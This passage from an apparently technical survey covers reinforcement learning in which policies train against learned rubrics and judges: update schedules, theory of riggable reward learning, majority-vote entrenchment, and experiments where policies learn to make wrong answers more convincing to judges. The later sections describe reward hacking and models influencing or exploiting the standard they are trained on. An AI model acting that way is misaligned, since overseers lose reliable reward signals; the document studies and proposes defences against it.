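These fixed parts protect against different errors. EvoLM's frozen judge keeps the meaning of a score fairly stable, but it applies whatever criteria it receives, so it cannot correct the generator if those criteria start rewarding the wrong thing. EvoRubric's meta-verifier can reject a bad criterion, but it is a copy of the original policy and has the same gaps in its knowledge. The base rubrics also limit how much of the reward depends on new criteria. J-Zero has no frozen scorer. Its main protection is what the judge learned from preference data before the run, which every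 update could erode. The RM-Bench results suggest that it had not eroded after ten iterations, or 80 judge updates.

Researchers can also bring in outside labels when they choose which run or checkpoint to report. Chu and colleagues stopped each run when its average benchmark score began to fall and kept the checkpoint before the decline. Many of those benchmarks have known answers, so a developer with no labels would not know when to stop.

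A few labels would therefore be useful for checking, even if none were used in training. A developer using temporal contrast could ask people to compare a few hundred pairs of earlier and later answers at several points in the run. If people preferred the later answer only about half the time, the generator would be learning mostly from noise or changes in style, and freezing it would be better.

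## Scheduling updates when the standard keeps changing

In joint training, every update to the policy or the criteria changes the other's task, which makes the problem *non-stationary*. The developer has to choose how often to update each one, in what order, and what should trigger an update.

### Why a moving standard is hard to train against

The best change to the policy depends on the current criteria, and the best change to the criteria depends on the current policy. A toy model shows how this can go wrong. Let x be how much longer the policy's answers are than they should be, and y how strongly the criteria favour length. The policy lengthens its answers when y is positive, and the criteria turn against length when x is positive. If both update at once with step size η, then

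new x = x + ηy

new y = y − ηx

Squaring and adding shows that x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step, so the answers swing more and more widely between too long and too short. With η = 0.1, the swings are about 64% wider after 100 steps. If the criteria are updated after the policy, using the new x, the swings stop growing but don't die out. They die out if y is also pulled back towards a fixed standard, shrinking by a fraction λ at each step, as long as λ is greater than η², which is 1% here. Real criteria do not simply oppose the policy, but the example suggests that the order of updates and the pull towards a fixed standard can both matter.

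Changing the criteria also makes old scores incomparable with new ones. Suppose four answers in a GRPO group are equally good, but the old criteria gave two of them 0.7 and stricter new criteria gave the other two 0.5. GRPO assigns the first two an advantage of +1 and the others −1, which trains the policy to favor the first two even though they are no better. All the answers in a group therefore need scores from the same version of the criteria.

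A judge is useful only if its criteria are about as demanding as the policy can handle. If each of eight answers meets a criterion with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that they all pass or all fail, so that the criterion cannot separate them, is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 1% when p is 0.5 but 66% when p is 0.95 or 0.05, so criteria that have become too hard for the policy are as uninformative as criteria that have become too easy.

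### Updating both sides at every step

The simplest schedule updates the policy and the criteria in every training step. *EvoRubrics* does this with two adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to one base model, so that training one role leaves the other's weights alone. For each medical question, the policy writes four answers and the generator writes several rubrics. A frozen judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer under every rubric, and each answer's reward is its average score. A rubric's reward has four equally weighted parts:

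- the standard deviation of the scores it gives the answers
- the variety of its criteria
- its similarity to the physicians' rubric for that question
- how much the answers improve, according to the physicians' rubric, after the policy revises them using the new one

The generator in this "adversarial" co-evolution gains nothing by making every answer fail, because its reward for separating answers is the standard deviation of their scores, which is zero when the scores are identical. Scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 earn 0.224 whichever answer comes top. Only the two parts of the reward that use the physicians' rubric favour the right order. The generator's learning rate is a quarter of the policy's, which should slow changes in the standard.

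These are the results for Qwen3-4B, as percentages. RaR-Medicine is a second medical benchmark, and FollowBench tests whether an answer satisfies every constraint in an instruction.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Supervised examples (starting point for the rows below) | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed physicians' rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
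| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without the physicians' rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

The version without the physicians' rubrics kept most of the gain on HealthBench but did much worse than the original model on the other two benchmarks. Fixed rubrics had the same problem, so leaving out the physicians' rubrics may not be the only cause. With the generator frozen, the policy still did better on HealthBench than with the physicians' rubrics, but worse than with the full method. This supports updating the generator during the run, but the evidence is limited because each experiment ran only once and the lead over fixed rubrics fell from 8.9 points to 3.9 with Qwen3-8B.

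*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also updates the policy and the rubric model on the same batch, but it delays using the learned scores to train the policy. Its agents answer questions by searching for evidence. The rubric model writes three criteria for each action and scores the action from −1 to 1. For the first few passes through the data, the policy learns only from whether its final answer is correct, while the rubric model trains on the policy's latest runs. After that, the action scores replace this correctness reward.

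The rubric model learns to make the step scores in a run add up to the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If three steps score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 in a successful run and 0.81 in a failed one. The total therefore keeps the same meaning however much the criteria change. Tian and colleagues also added a KL penalty that keeps the rubric's wording close to the starting rubric model's, because the model could otherwise write meaningless text that happened to produce convenient scores.

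Fixing the total does not determine which step deserves the credit, since scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 would fit equally well. In the trained models, the final action scored higher in a successful run than in a failed one 82–87% of the time. For searches, this was true only 58–65% of the time, so the scores were of little use for judging the early decisions.

ARCO had the highest accuracy in all six combinations of model and benchmark, leading the next-best method by 0.8 to 2.8 points. These leads are modest, given that each benchmark had 500 questions. Tian and colleagues did not test using the learned scores from the start of training or freezing the rubric model, so the delay is a sensible precaution without direct evidence. They found that the rubric model can be small. On one benchmark, the policy reached 42.8% with a rubric model of either 0.6 or 4 billion parameters, and 42.0% with 8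 billion.

### What fixed alternation misses

Alternating between the two sides gives each a stable target for a while, but a fixed timetable may switch too early or too late. Xu and colleagues' variance argument for Rubric-ARM does not help here, because it concerns which side should train first and not how long each phase should last. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, examined a run on EvoLM's 50-step schedule, using the same 100 questions at each checkpoint:

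| Step | Rubrics in a valid format | Groups with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70% | 32% |
| 400 | 87% | 27% |
| 600 | 99% | 27% |
| 800 | 95% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 44% |

Between steps 500 and 1,000, the policy's average on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0. Ties also increase the compute needed, because EvoLM replaces tied groups. Filling a batch of 64 takes about 90 questions when 29% of groups tie and about 114 when 44% do.

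Chen and colleagues conclude that better rubrics do not necessarily produce more informative rewards. But the share of valid rubrics fell between steps 800 and 1,000, just as ties became more common, so worse rubrics may explain part of the increase in ties. The increase also appears at only one checkpoint. The stronger point is that ties can have different causes, and a fixed update schedule treats them all the same way.

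### How RACE decides what to update

Their method, RACE, keeps EvoLM's shared weights and small frozen judge. It sorts each group of eight answers before updating the policy:

1. If the rewards vary enough, the group is informative, and the policy learns from it.
2. If the rewards are nearly identical and the answers are too alike in wording and meaning, RACE skips the group.
3. If the rewards are nearly identical but the answers differ, RACE blames the rubric. The policy skips the group, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers go into a pool for training the generator.

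At the start, rewards count as nearly identical if their standard deviation is at most 0.03 or at least 70% of the pairs of answers tie. Suppose seven answers score 0.9 and one scores 0.8. Of the 28 pairs, 21 (75%) tie, so the policy update skips the group. Ordinary GRPO would give the lower-scoring answer an advantage of −2.65, a strong push based on a 0.1 difference in a small judge's scores.

If the eight answers are different enough, the pair scoring 0.9 and 0.8 enters the pool. The generator later writes new rubrics for the question, and the judge scores both stored answers under each one. Each rubric's reward is the new gap divided by the old gap or 0.05, whichever is larger, with the result limited to the range −1 to 1. A rubric that produces a gap of 0.05 in the same direction gets 0.5, and one that reverses the original gap gets −1.

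This reward has two weaknesses. A new rubric gets the maximum reward just by reproducing the old gap of 0.1, even though RACE stored the pair because that gap was too small. Only 12% of rewards reached either limit, so new rubrics usually separated the answers less than the old ones had. Some of the original gap was probably noise, since each pair consists of the answers with the old rubric's most extreme scores. More seriously, RACE uses the old rubric's scores to determine which answer is better, so it trains the generator to preserve an ordering from a rubric it has just classified as a failure.

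The third category can also include groups in which nothing is wrong. Eight correct solutions to a math problem may use different methods and all deserve full marks. Training a rubric to score them differently encourages it to make distinctions that do not matter.

RACE also uses measurements to decide when to switch phases. During policy training, it tracks the share of groups whose rewards are high on average and vary little. When a smoothed average of this share reaches about 40%, the generator starts training. Policy training resumes when the generator's average reward over five steps exceeds its average over the previous five by no more than about 0.005.

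RACE adjusts these thresholds during the run to aim for policy phases of 25 steps and generator phases of 12, so it still has a rough schedule. Policy phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second, as high scores with little variation built up sooner.

### How much RACE improved training

After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM. It scored higher on all eight and used 200 generator updates instead of 500. Its rubrics also scored higher on RewardBench 2, at 49.2 compared with 46.0 for EvoLM's.

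RACE reduced ties but did not eliminate them. Tied groups made up 24.5% of all groups over the run and 22.4% near the end, compared with 44% for the fixed schedule after the same number of policy updates, though the two measurements used different questions. In 95.5% of the tied groups, all eight answers scored at least 0.8. The policy may have mastered the criteria, the small judge may have been too lenient, or both.

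The ablations suggest that the parts help mainly in combination:

| Version | RewardBench 2 | Policy average |
|---|---|---|
| Full RACE | 49.2 | 73.0 |
| Thresholds never adjust | 47.1 | 72.1 |
| Generator trains on random data instead of the pool | 47.9 | 71.4 |
| Random phase lengths | 45.3 | 71.4 |
| Fixed 50-step phases, with sorting | 44.3 | 71.3 |
| Only tied groups filtered out | 45.1 | 70.9 |
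| Policy learns from every group | 48.7 | 70.8 |

Sorting on a fixed schedule gave the same policy average as EvoLM, so sorting alone seems to have added little. The evidence for timing the phases by measurement is stronger, because both versions without it also did clearly worse on RewardBench 2.

However, the settings matter as much as the method. When Chen and colleagues shortened the target phases to 10 and 5 steps, the policy's average fell to 71.4, about the same as EvoLM's. It also fell to 71.4 when they lowered the target share of skipped groups from 20% to 10%. About two-thirds of the second drop came from one reasoning benchmark, BBH, where the score fell from 72.3 to 63.8. Such a large change on one benchmark suggests that random variation may account for some of RACE's lead.

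Even the 20% target is questionable, because exact ties alone made up 24.5% of groups. To approach the target, the software would narrow its definition of "nearly identical" until it skipped little besides exact ties, which GRPO ignores anyway. Monitoring ties is therefore better justified than using these particular thresholds.

### Evidence on criteria that lag behind

*When the Critic Falls Behind* tests a lagging standard in a different setting. The agent's weights never change. Instead, its system, RuHarness, repeatedly edits the agent's *harness*, which includes its instructions, tools and memory, using criteria drawn from failed runs. These are the success rates on unseen tasks with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B:

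| Version | Average | Knowledge work | Code | Other three domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 44.2 | 40.0 | 65.1 | 38.7 |
| Harness edited without a rubric | 45.8 | 44.0 | 65.1 | 40.0 |
| Initial rubric kept throughout | 44.4 | 34.0 | 57.0 | 43.6 |
| Rubric updated each round | 53.7 | 52.0 | 69.8 | 48.9 |

On average, the frozen rubric was only 1.4 points worse than no rubric, and it helped in three of the five domains. The 9.3-point advantage of updating the rubric is much more convincing, and updating did better than freezing in every domain. In knowledge work, the frozen criteria caught a shrinking share of the agent's failures as the harness changed, while the updated criteria still caught most of them.

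RuHarness guides each round with only the ten most useful active criteria, and using the whole ranked pool lowered the average from 53.7 to 49.0. It sets a criterion aside when fewer than 5% of runs violate it for three rounds, and brings it back if the violation rate reaches 15%. The gap between these thresholds keeps small fluctuations from switching a criterion on and off. Keeping inactive criteria for a while also makes sense because an old fault can return once training no longer penalises it.

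The results also suggest waiting before judging whether a change has worked. After a criterion joined the top ten, the agent violated it about as often as before in the next round, and the rate fell only in later rounds. Policy training may have a different delay, but replacing a criterion after one disappointing measurement could be hasty.

### Freezing a version and testing its replacement

Another option is to freeze the criteria during each round of policy training and revise them between rounds. *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used this schedule to train an agent that predicts the charges, applicable laws and prison terms in Chinese criminal cases. The criteria are rubrics for judging the agent's search queries, and a separate outcome reward is based on known verdicts.

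After each round, the updated policy attempts the training cases again. A language model compares better and worse attempts at the same case and proposes new criteria. The method merges these with the old ones and tests them all on held-out pairs of attempts. It keeps a criterion, old or new, only if it consistently gives higher scores to the queries from the better attempt. Training stops when a round improves a fixed validation score by less than a set amount.

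Over three rounds with equal numbers of training steps, the gains from the initial rubrics shrank, while the policy trained with revised rubrics kept improving. This supports updating the rubrics between rounds, but Yang and colleagues did not compare it with updating them at every step. The full method averaged 61.5% across all measures, compared with 59.9% for GRPO with outcome rewards alone.

The held-out pairs used in the retest come from attempts collected before reinforcement learning began, and the published algorithm does not refresh them. A criterion for a mistake that only the improved policy makes might therefore fail the retest, because the old attempts contain no examples of it. A developer could avoid this by keeping the old pairs to check whether an update had lost something useful and adding recent pairs to check whether it had gained anything.

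In *Reward Engine*, Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for freezing a version of the standard while it is in use. They object to EvoRubrics because its standard changes at every step. Their system writes tests and rubrics for an office task, tries them on labelled examples, and repairs the ones that give wrong verdicts. It then freezes them while the agent revises its work and the system chooses between versions of that work.

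A repair has to fix at least one wrong verdict, leave no example undecided, and preserve every verdict that was already right. Suppose the current version is right on 17 of 20 examples. A repair that fixes two errors but breaks one correct verdict would raise the total to 18, and the system would still reject it. The rule prevents gradual backsliding, but it can also block a better version. Language models supply the labels, which may be wrong, so the rule can also preserve verdicts that match wrong labels.

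With the frozen criteria, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on one benchmark and from 78.4% to 83.7% on another. These results show that frozen criteria can be useful, but they do not show that freezing caused the improvement, because Feng and colleagues did not compare frozen criteria with criteria that changed during use. They also trained no policy weights.

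For a long training run, the versioned approach seems the safest default, because the developer can test each version before the policy learns from it. Updating at every step makes more sense when known answers or expert rubrics continually correct the criteria, as in ARCO and EvoRubrics.

### Reading the training curves

A developer can spot most scheduling problems by logging the share of tied groups, whether they tie at high or low scores, how much the answers vary, the version of the criteria, and the score from a frozen evaluator. The adjustments below are reasonable first steps, though most have not been tested in controlled experiments.

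| Symptom | Likely cause | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| More groups tie at high scores, but the answers differ | The criteria are too easy, the judge is too lenient, or the answers are equally good | Read a sample; update the criteria or judge only if real differences in quality remain |
| More groups tie at low scores | The criteria are too demanding, or the rubrics are malformed | Check the format, then add partial credit or easier criteria |
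| Groups tie and the answers are nearly identical | The policy has lost variety | Sample more varied answers or strengthen the policy's KL penalty; leave the rubric alone |
| The average reward jumps when the criteria change | The new version is more lenient or stricter | Compare rewards only within a version, and score saved checkpoints with both |
| Length or style swings back and forth | Each side is overreacting to the other's last update | Slow the generator's learning rate or strengthen its anchor |
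| The generator's reward stops rising | It has learned what it can from the current pairs | Return to policy training and collect new pairs |
| A growing share of failures violates no criterion | The criteria are lagging behind the policy | Write criteria from recent failures and test them before use |
| The training reward rises while the frozen evaluator's score falls | The policy is exploiting the criteria, or the criteria have drifted | Pause, return to the last good checkpoint, and test the criteria on labelled pairs |
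| A new version does worse on old labelled pairs | The update has lost a useful distinction | Keep the old version, or restore the missing criterion |

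## How a model can influence the standard it is trained on

When the criteria learn from the policy's answers, each version of the criteria shapes the data for the next, because it determines which answers the policy learns to give. The loop includes no check on whether an answer is good. If the first criteria wrongly reward answers that recommend an outdated treatment, the policy recommends it more often, and the next criteria learn from answers in which that advice is common and highly rated. Correcting the error requires information from outside the loop, such as a known answer or a doctor's label.

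A policy influences the standard it is trained on when its behavior changes that standard. This differs from ordinary reward hacking, which can happen while the judge stays the same. The reward rises in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from a rising reward which one is happening.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied an agent that has to learn its reward function while it is already trying to maximise it. The agent's actions and observations form a history, and a learning process turns that history into beliefs about which reward function is the right one. The process is *riggable* if the agent can change the expected result by behaving differently. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, so that the agent's actions can reveal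 it but not alter it. An uninfluenceable process satisfies

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is the history, and the sum runs over the possible worlds μ. The history matters only as evidence about which world the agent is in.

Their main example is a child who asks one parent which career to value and accepts the answer. Valuing banking will bring the child a reward of 10, and valuing medicine a reward of 1, because a banking career is easier to achieve. Whether the child can influence the standard depends on what the parents would say:

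| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, with equal chances of "banker" and "doctor" | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each says "banker" or "doctor" with equal chances, independently | None on average, but it settles the matter when they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | It determines the answer | Riggable |

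In the last case, the child chooses the standard by choosing which parent to ask. A child who wants the highest reward asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1. Suppose that asking her also lowers the reward by 1, whichever career the child ends up valuing. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1, even though asking the father would be better by either standard (10 instead of 9 for a banker, and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor). Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to make this kind of pointless sacrifice.

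In the middle case, each answer has a one-half chance whichever parent the child asks, so the child cannot shift the average. But when the parents disagree, no fact about the world determines the right career. If the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", treating each parent's answer as correct would make banking and medicine each the one right career in the same world, which is a contradiction.

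Even an unriggable process can have very bad results. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent can swap its goal from winning to losing before the toss. The process is unriggable because the goal is equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black whether or not the agent swaps. The agent will still swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

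Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. In the middle case, the construction gives each world a blended goal. If both parents would say "banker", the goal is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's, and the reverse if both would say "doctor". If they would disagree, the goal is half of each reward. When the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to say either, so the two remaining blends average to the banker's reward.

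The agent behaves identically under both processes, so the theorem is less reassuring than it may sound. The chess player would still choose to lose. The standard would now depend only on facts about the world, but nobody meant to use those facts.

### The counterfactual remedy

Any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if the agent has to use the reward function that it *would have learned* by following some default policy. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to pursue whatever goal an envelope contains an hour from now. The agent can write the goal itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if it is instead told to pursue the goal the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on.

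They tested the idea in a small grid world, using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action by trial and error. Money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west, the mother is two steps east, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The default policy is to ask the mother, so her answer defines the correct goal. An agent that asks nobody remains evenly split between the two goals.

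| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent, by its own learned goal | Ordinary agent, by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree on either, with equal chances | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer that is already certain. In the second, it takes the money while still undecided and never asks, because either parent would say "doctor" and make the money worthless. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and gets the wrong goal whenever the parents disagree, which is half the time.

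The remedy's drawback is that someone has to specify the default policy and work out what it would have led to. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### How far the theory applies to rubrics

Rubric training shares the theory's basic structure because the learned standard depends on a history that the policy helps produce. Under temporal contrast, for example, whatever the policy has recently moved towards counts as better. At the other extreme, a program compares answers with a stored key, which nothing the policy writes can change. RLCER lies between the two, because its known answers are fixed but the criteria that pass its test depend on which solutions the policy writes.

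Some safeguards resemble the counterfactual remedy because they rely on material from before training could affect it. For example, EvoRubric uses base rubrics, and LegalEvolver tests new criteria on old attempts.

However, a standard can be both adaptive and uninfluenceable. When Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare new clips of an agent's behaviour, the agent affected which clips people compared, but not which clip they would prefer in a given pair. Such labels provide new information about a fixed standard, as long as the behaviour does not mislead the people judging it. The risk comes from labels that the policy partly determines, rather than from updating itself.

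The analogy does not extend to incentives. In the grid world, one episode includes both asking a parent and collecting the reward, so the agent gets credit for steering its own goal. It can learn to do this even through simple trial and error. GRPO scores each answer under the current criteria, without accounting for how the answer will affect later criteria. It also compares answers only within a group, so nothing in the update rewards the policy for seeking an easier standard.

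The policy can still shift the criteria as a side effect, in whichever direction the loop amplifies. The theory is therefore more useful for finding where influence is possible than for predicting what training will do. It would apply more directly to an agent that could change its criteria before the final score, or to a model that understood how its answers would affect later training and acted on that.

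### Why rewarding the majority answer entrenches it

The simplest standard a policy can provide for its own training is its most common answer. The policy answers a question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. Because this method uses no judge model, researchers can work out exactly what the training loop does.

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, analyse this under GRPO, treating all wrong answers as a single answer. Let p be the probability that the policy answers correctly, and suppose C of its K answers are correct, where K is odd. Working through the advantages, the update changes the log-odds of the correct answer in proportion to

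√(C(K − C)) / K

The change is positive if the correct answers are in the majority and negative if they are in the minority. A group with C correct answers and a group with K − C therefore push equally hard in opposite directions, and the average update depends on which kind of group is more common. The ratio of their probabilities is

(p / (1 − p))^(2C − K)

When C is more than half of K, this ratio is above 1 if p is above one half and below 1 if p is below one half. So on average, the policy moves towards whichever answer it already gives more than half the time. An even split is unstable because a small shift in either direction tends to grow.

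Suppose a policy gives the right answer 40% of the time (p = 0.4) and samples three answers per question. Two of the three are correct in 28.8% of groups, and training then pushes towards the right answer. Only one is correct in 43.2% of groups, and training pushes equally hard towards the wrong answer. In the other 28%, all three agree and nothing changes. Because training pushes towards the wrong answer more often, the right answer gradually disappears.

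*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for any number of possible answers, in which the probability of the policy's most likely answer converges to 1. A wrong answer can therefore win without a majority, for example if it starts at 40% and the right answer starts at 30%. The proof assumes that training can adjust each answer's probability separately, that the KL penalty is small, and that the updates are smooth.

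Real training is less predictable because it uses a limited number of samples. *SIMIT* (2026) points out that the most frequent answer in a sample may not be the model's likeliest one. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes training as a race between the leading answers, whose outcome is random even when each step is small. Chance can therefore determine whether a right answer wins when it starts slightly ahead or slightly behind.

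GRPO also penalises disagreement more as agreement grows, a problem that *JURY-RL* (2026) emphasises. If seven of eight responses give the same wrong answer and the eighth is correct, training pushes against the correct one about seven times as hard as it pushes towards each of the others.

Majority voting can still bring a large early gain, even if accuracy then stops well short of 100%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 63.6% on a mathematics benchmark before training, 67.4% after GRPO with known answers, and 67.8% after training on its own majority answers. Suppose a policy is right half the time on average, but its majority answer is right on 70% of questions. Driving every question to its majority answer would raise accuracy to 70% but make the errors on the other 30% permanent. Zhang and colleagues saw performance collapse later in majority-vote training,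 which they attribute to this effect.

### Taking the label from another model

Yang and colleagues try to stop a model from setting its own standard by training two models that share no weights and rewarding each for matching the other's majority answer. In their experiments, training a model on its own majority answers eventually collapsed, while their method, Co-RL, stayed stable. Models trained with Co-RL without any known answers scored 3.0 to 7.9 points higher than the untrained models, averaged over seven text benchmarks.

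The second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Models from different families shared fewer errors before training than models from the same family, and they still disagreed on more problems during training. Two models from the same family soon agreed on most answers, so each had less to correct in the other.

The more accurate model does not necessarily determine which answer both models learn, either. Suppose one model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and the other 30%. Each trains towards the other's majority answer, so at first the weaker model improves and the stronger one gets worse. In the same idealised setting, with equal learning rates, both models converge on the majority answer of whichever started further from an even split. Here that is the model at 30%, so both end up giving the wrong answer. A second learning model makes the standard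 less dependent on either policy, but it does not keep the standard tied to the correct answer.

### How wrong answers became more convincing

Judges that read an answer before grading it have a different weakness. Zhou (2026) measured it in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and then judged them without seeing the known answers. Zhou paired accepted and rejected answers to the same question and trained the policy on these preference pairs with DPO. The experiment ran for two such rounds and used three random seeds.

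Zhou made the policy inaccurate by turning off its thinking mode and requiring a short structured answer, so that the judge would have plenty of wrong answers to accept or reject. Zhou also checked every final answer against the known one, but never gave the results to the judge or used them in training. On the 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

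To see where the extra passes came from, the pass rate can be split into two parts:

pass rate = accuracy × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Before training, the policy was right 20.9% of the time, and the judge accepted 96.4% of the right answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones. Right answers therefore contributed 0.20 to the pass rate and wrong ones 0.51, for a total of 0.72 after rounding. For one trained policy, the judge accepted 90.6% of wrong answers and still about 96% of right ones. Almost all of the increase in the pass rate came from wrong answers becoming more acceptable to the judge.

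The gap between pass rate and accuracy can never exceed 1 − accuracy, because the pass rate cannot exceed 1. When both figures are measured at the same time, this bound is true by arithmetic, although Zhou calls it "falsifiable". It becomes a prediction only when it uses the accuracy from before training, because accuracy could then fall and the gap could exceed the bound. The bound is mainly useful for showing where self-judging could mislead the most. At an accuracy of 0.209, the largest possible gap was 0.791, and the average observed gap was 0.735.

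The judge's reward seems to have caused the inflation. When Zhou kept the training method and data the same but rewarded answers that matched the known ones, the gap changed little and accuracy rose by 0.03. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average and neatly laid out. Their arithmetic was wrong, but they did not look like crude tricks.

Zhou describes one model as both policy and judge, but does not state whether the judge received the policy's updated weights between rounds. In a separate measurement, Zhou froze the original judge and gave it the trained policy's wrong answers. The share it accepted still rose, from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8-billion one and from 0.60 to 0.89 for the 14-billion one. Because only the answers had changed, this is strong evidence that training on self-judgments can exploit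 the judge's weaknesses, but not that the policy changed the standard.

### Why adding judges did not help

Models that had played no part in Zhou's training also accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 48% to 57%, Gemma-3-12B's from 76% to 92%, and Qwen3-14B's from 57% to 77%. A panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accepted it still passed 55% of wrong answers in the most favourable run and 65% on average over three runs.

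A panel of judges works best when its members make unrelated mistakes. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer only 12.5% of the time. But because plausibility influences all three, they all accept 36.5% of wrong answers. If the policy then learns to write only plausible wrong answers, the figure rises to 72.9%.

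Zhou proves more generally that if each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it is, no way of combining their verdicts avoids the problem, unless extra votes in favour can sometimes turn an acceptance into a rejection. The proof assumes that one shared quality links the judges' verdicts, so it would not cover a panel in which one member runs code or looks up facts.

Using the strict panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

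### Making the judge answer first

A judge told to solve the problem itself before grading still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. The share fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer first and could accept only a match, even though it could still see the policy's answer. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished solving the problem worked about equally well, and with the answer hidden, the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

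If the judge works independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

The judge solved about 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at 7%. An acceptance rate of 71.9% therefore shows that the policy's answer influenced the judge's verdict even when the judge was told to recompute.

The remedy also prevented the inflation when it was used as a training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over the whole experiment. The policy's accuracy at mathematics barely changed.

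The experiment is a favourable test because the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the restricted policy solved about 20%. A model judging itself at the limit of its ability would have no such advantage. If the same model wrote both answers under the same conditions, the reward would measure its agreement with itself and could entrench a wrong answer, as majority voting does. Zhou acknowledges that shared errors would weaken the protection.

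The remedy failed for a weak judge in tests on code. Zhou had judges choose among 16 candidate programs for each problem, without any training, and compared the pass rate of the chosen programs with the share that really worked. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs an answer that can be matched, so it does not yet apply to essays or advice.

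### How general the inflation is

The inflation was much smaller when Zhou let the policy reason at length on a harder variant of the problems. The policy started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was 0.086. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the policy started at 89% and there was no inflation; the judge was slightly too strict, with a gap of −0.041.

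A judge can be poor even when the gap is small. With reasoning allowed, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but wrong answers were too rare for this to raise the overall pass rate much. The same judge could be far less reliable on harder questions, where the policy makes more mistakes.

Self-judging can fail badly, but the effect varied between runs and models. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Llama-3.1-8B showed a weaker effect, probably because it was a stricter judge that initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, which left less to exploit.

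### RLME and a few known answers

In a longer experiment, Rentschler and Roberts (2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K with a method called RLME. For each solution the policy generates, the reward is the log probability that the current policy assigns to "yes" when prompted with that solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The policy and the judge share the same weights throughout, so every update changes both.

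At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a run that used the known answers. A frozen copy of the starting model did about as well in the judge's role, so the changes to the judge's weights made little visible difference at this stage.

Rentschler and Roberts kept training well after accuracy had levelled off. The reward continued to rise, but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions had become formulaic and increasingly detached from the problem, with repetition and empty assurances that the answer was right, and the judge tended to agree with them. Adding three frozen models from other families to the judging made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

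The researchers put the correct answer in the judge's prompt for a random share of the training questions and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the questions and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

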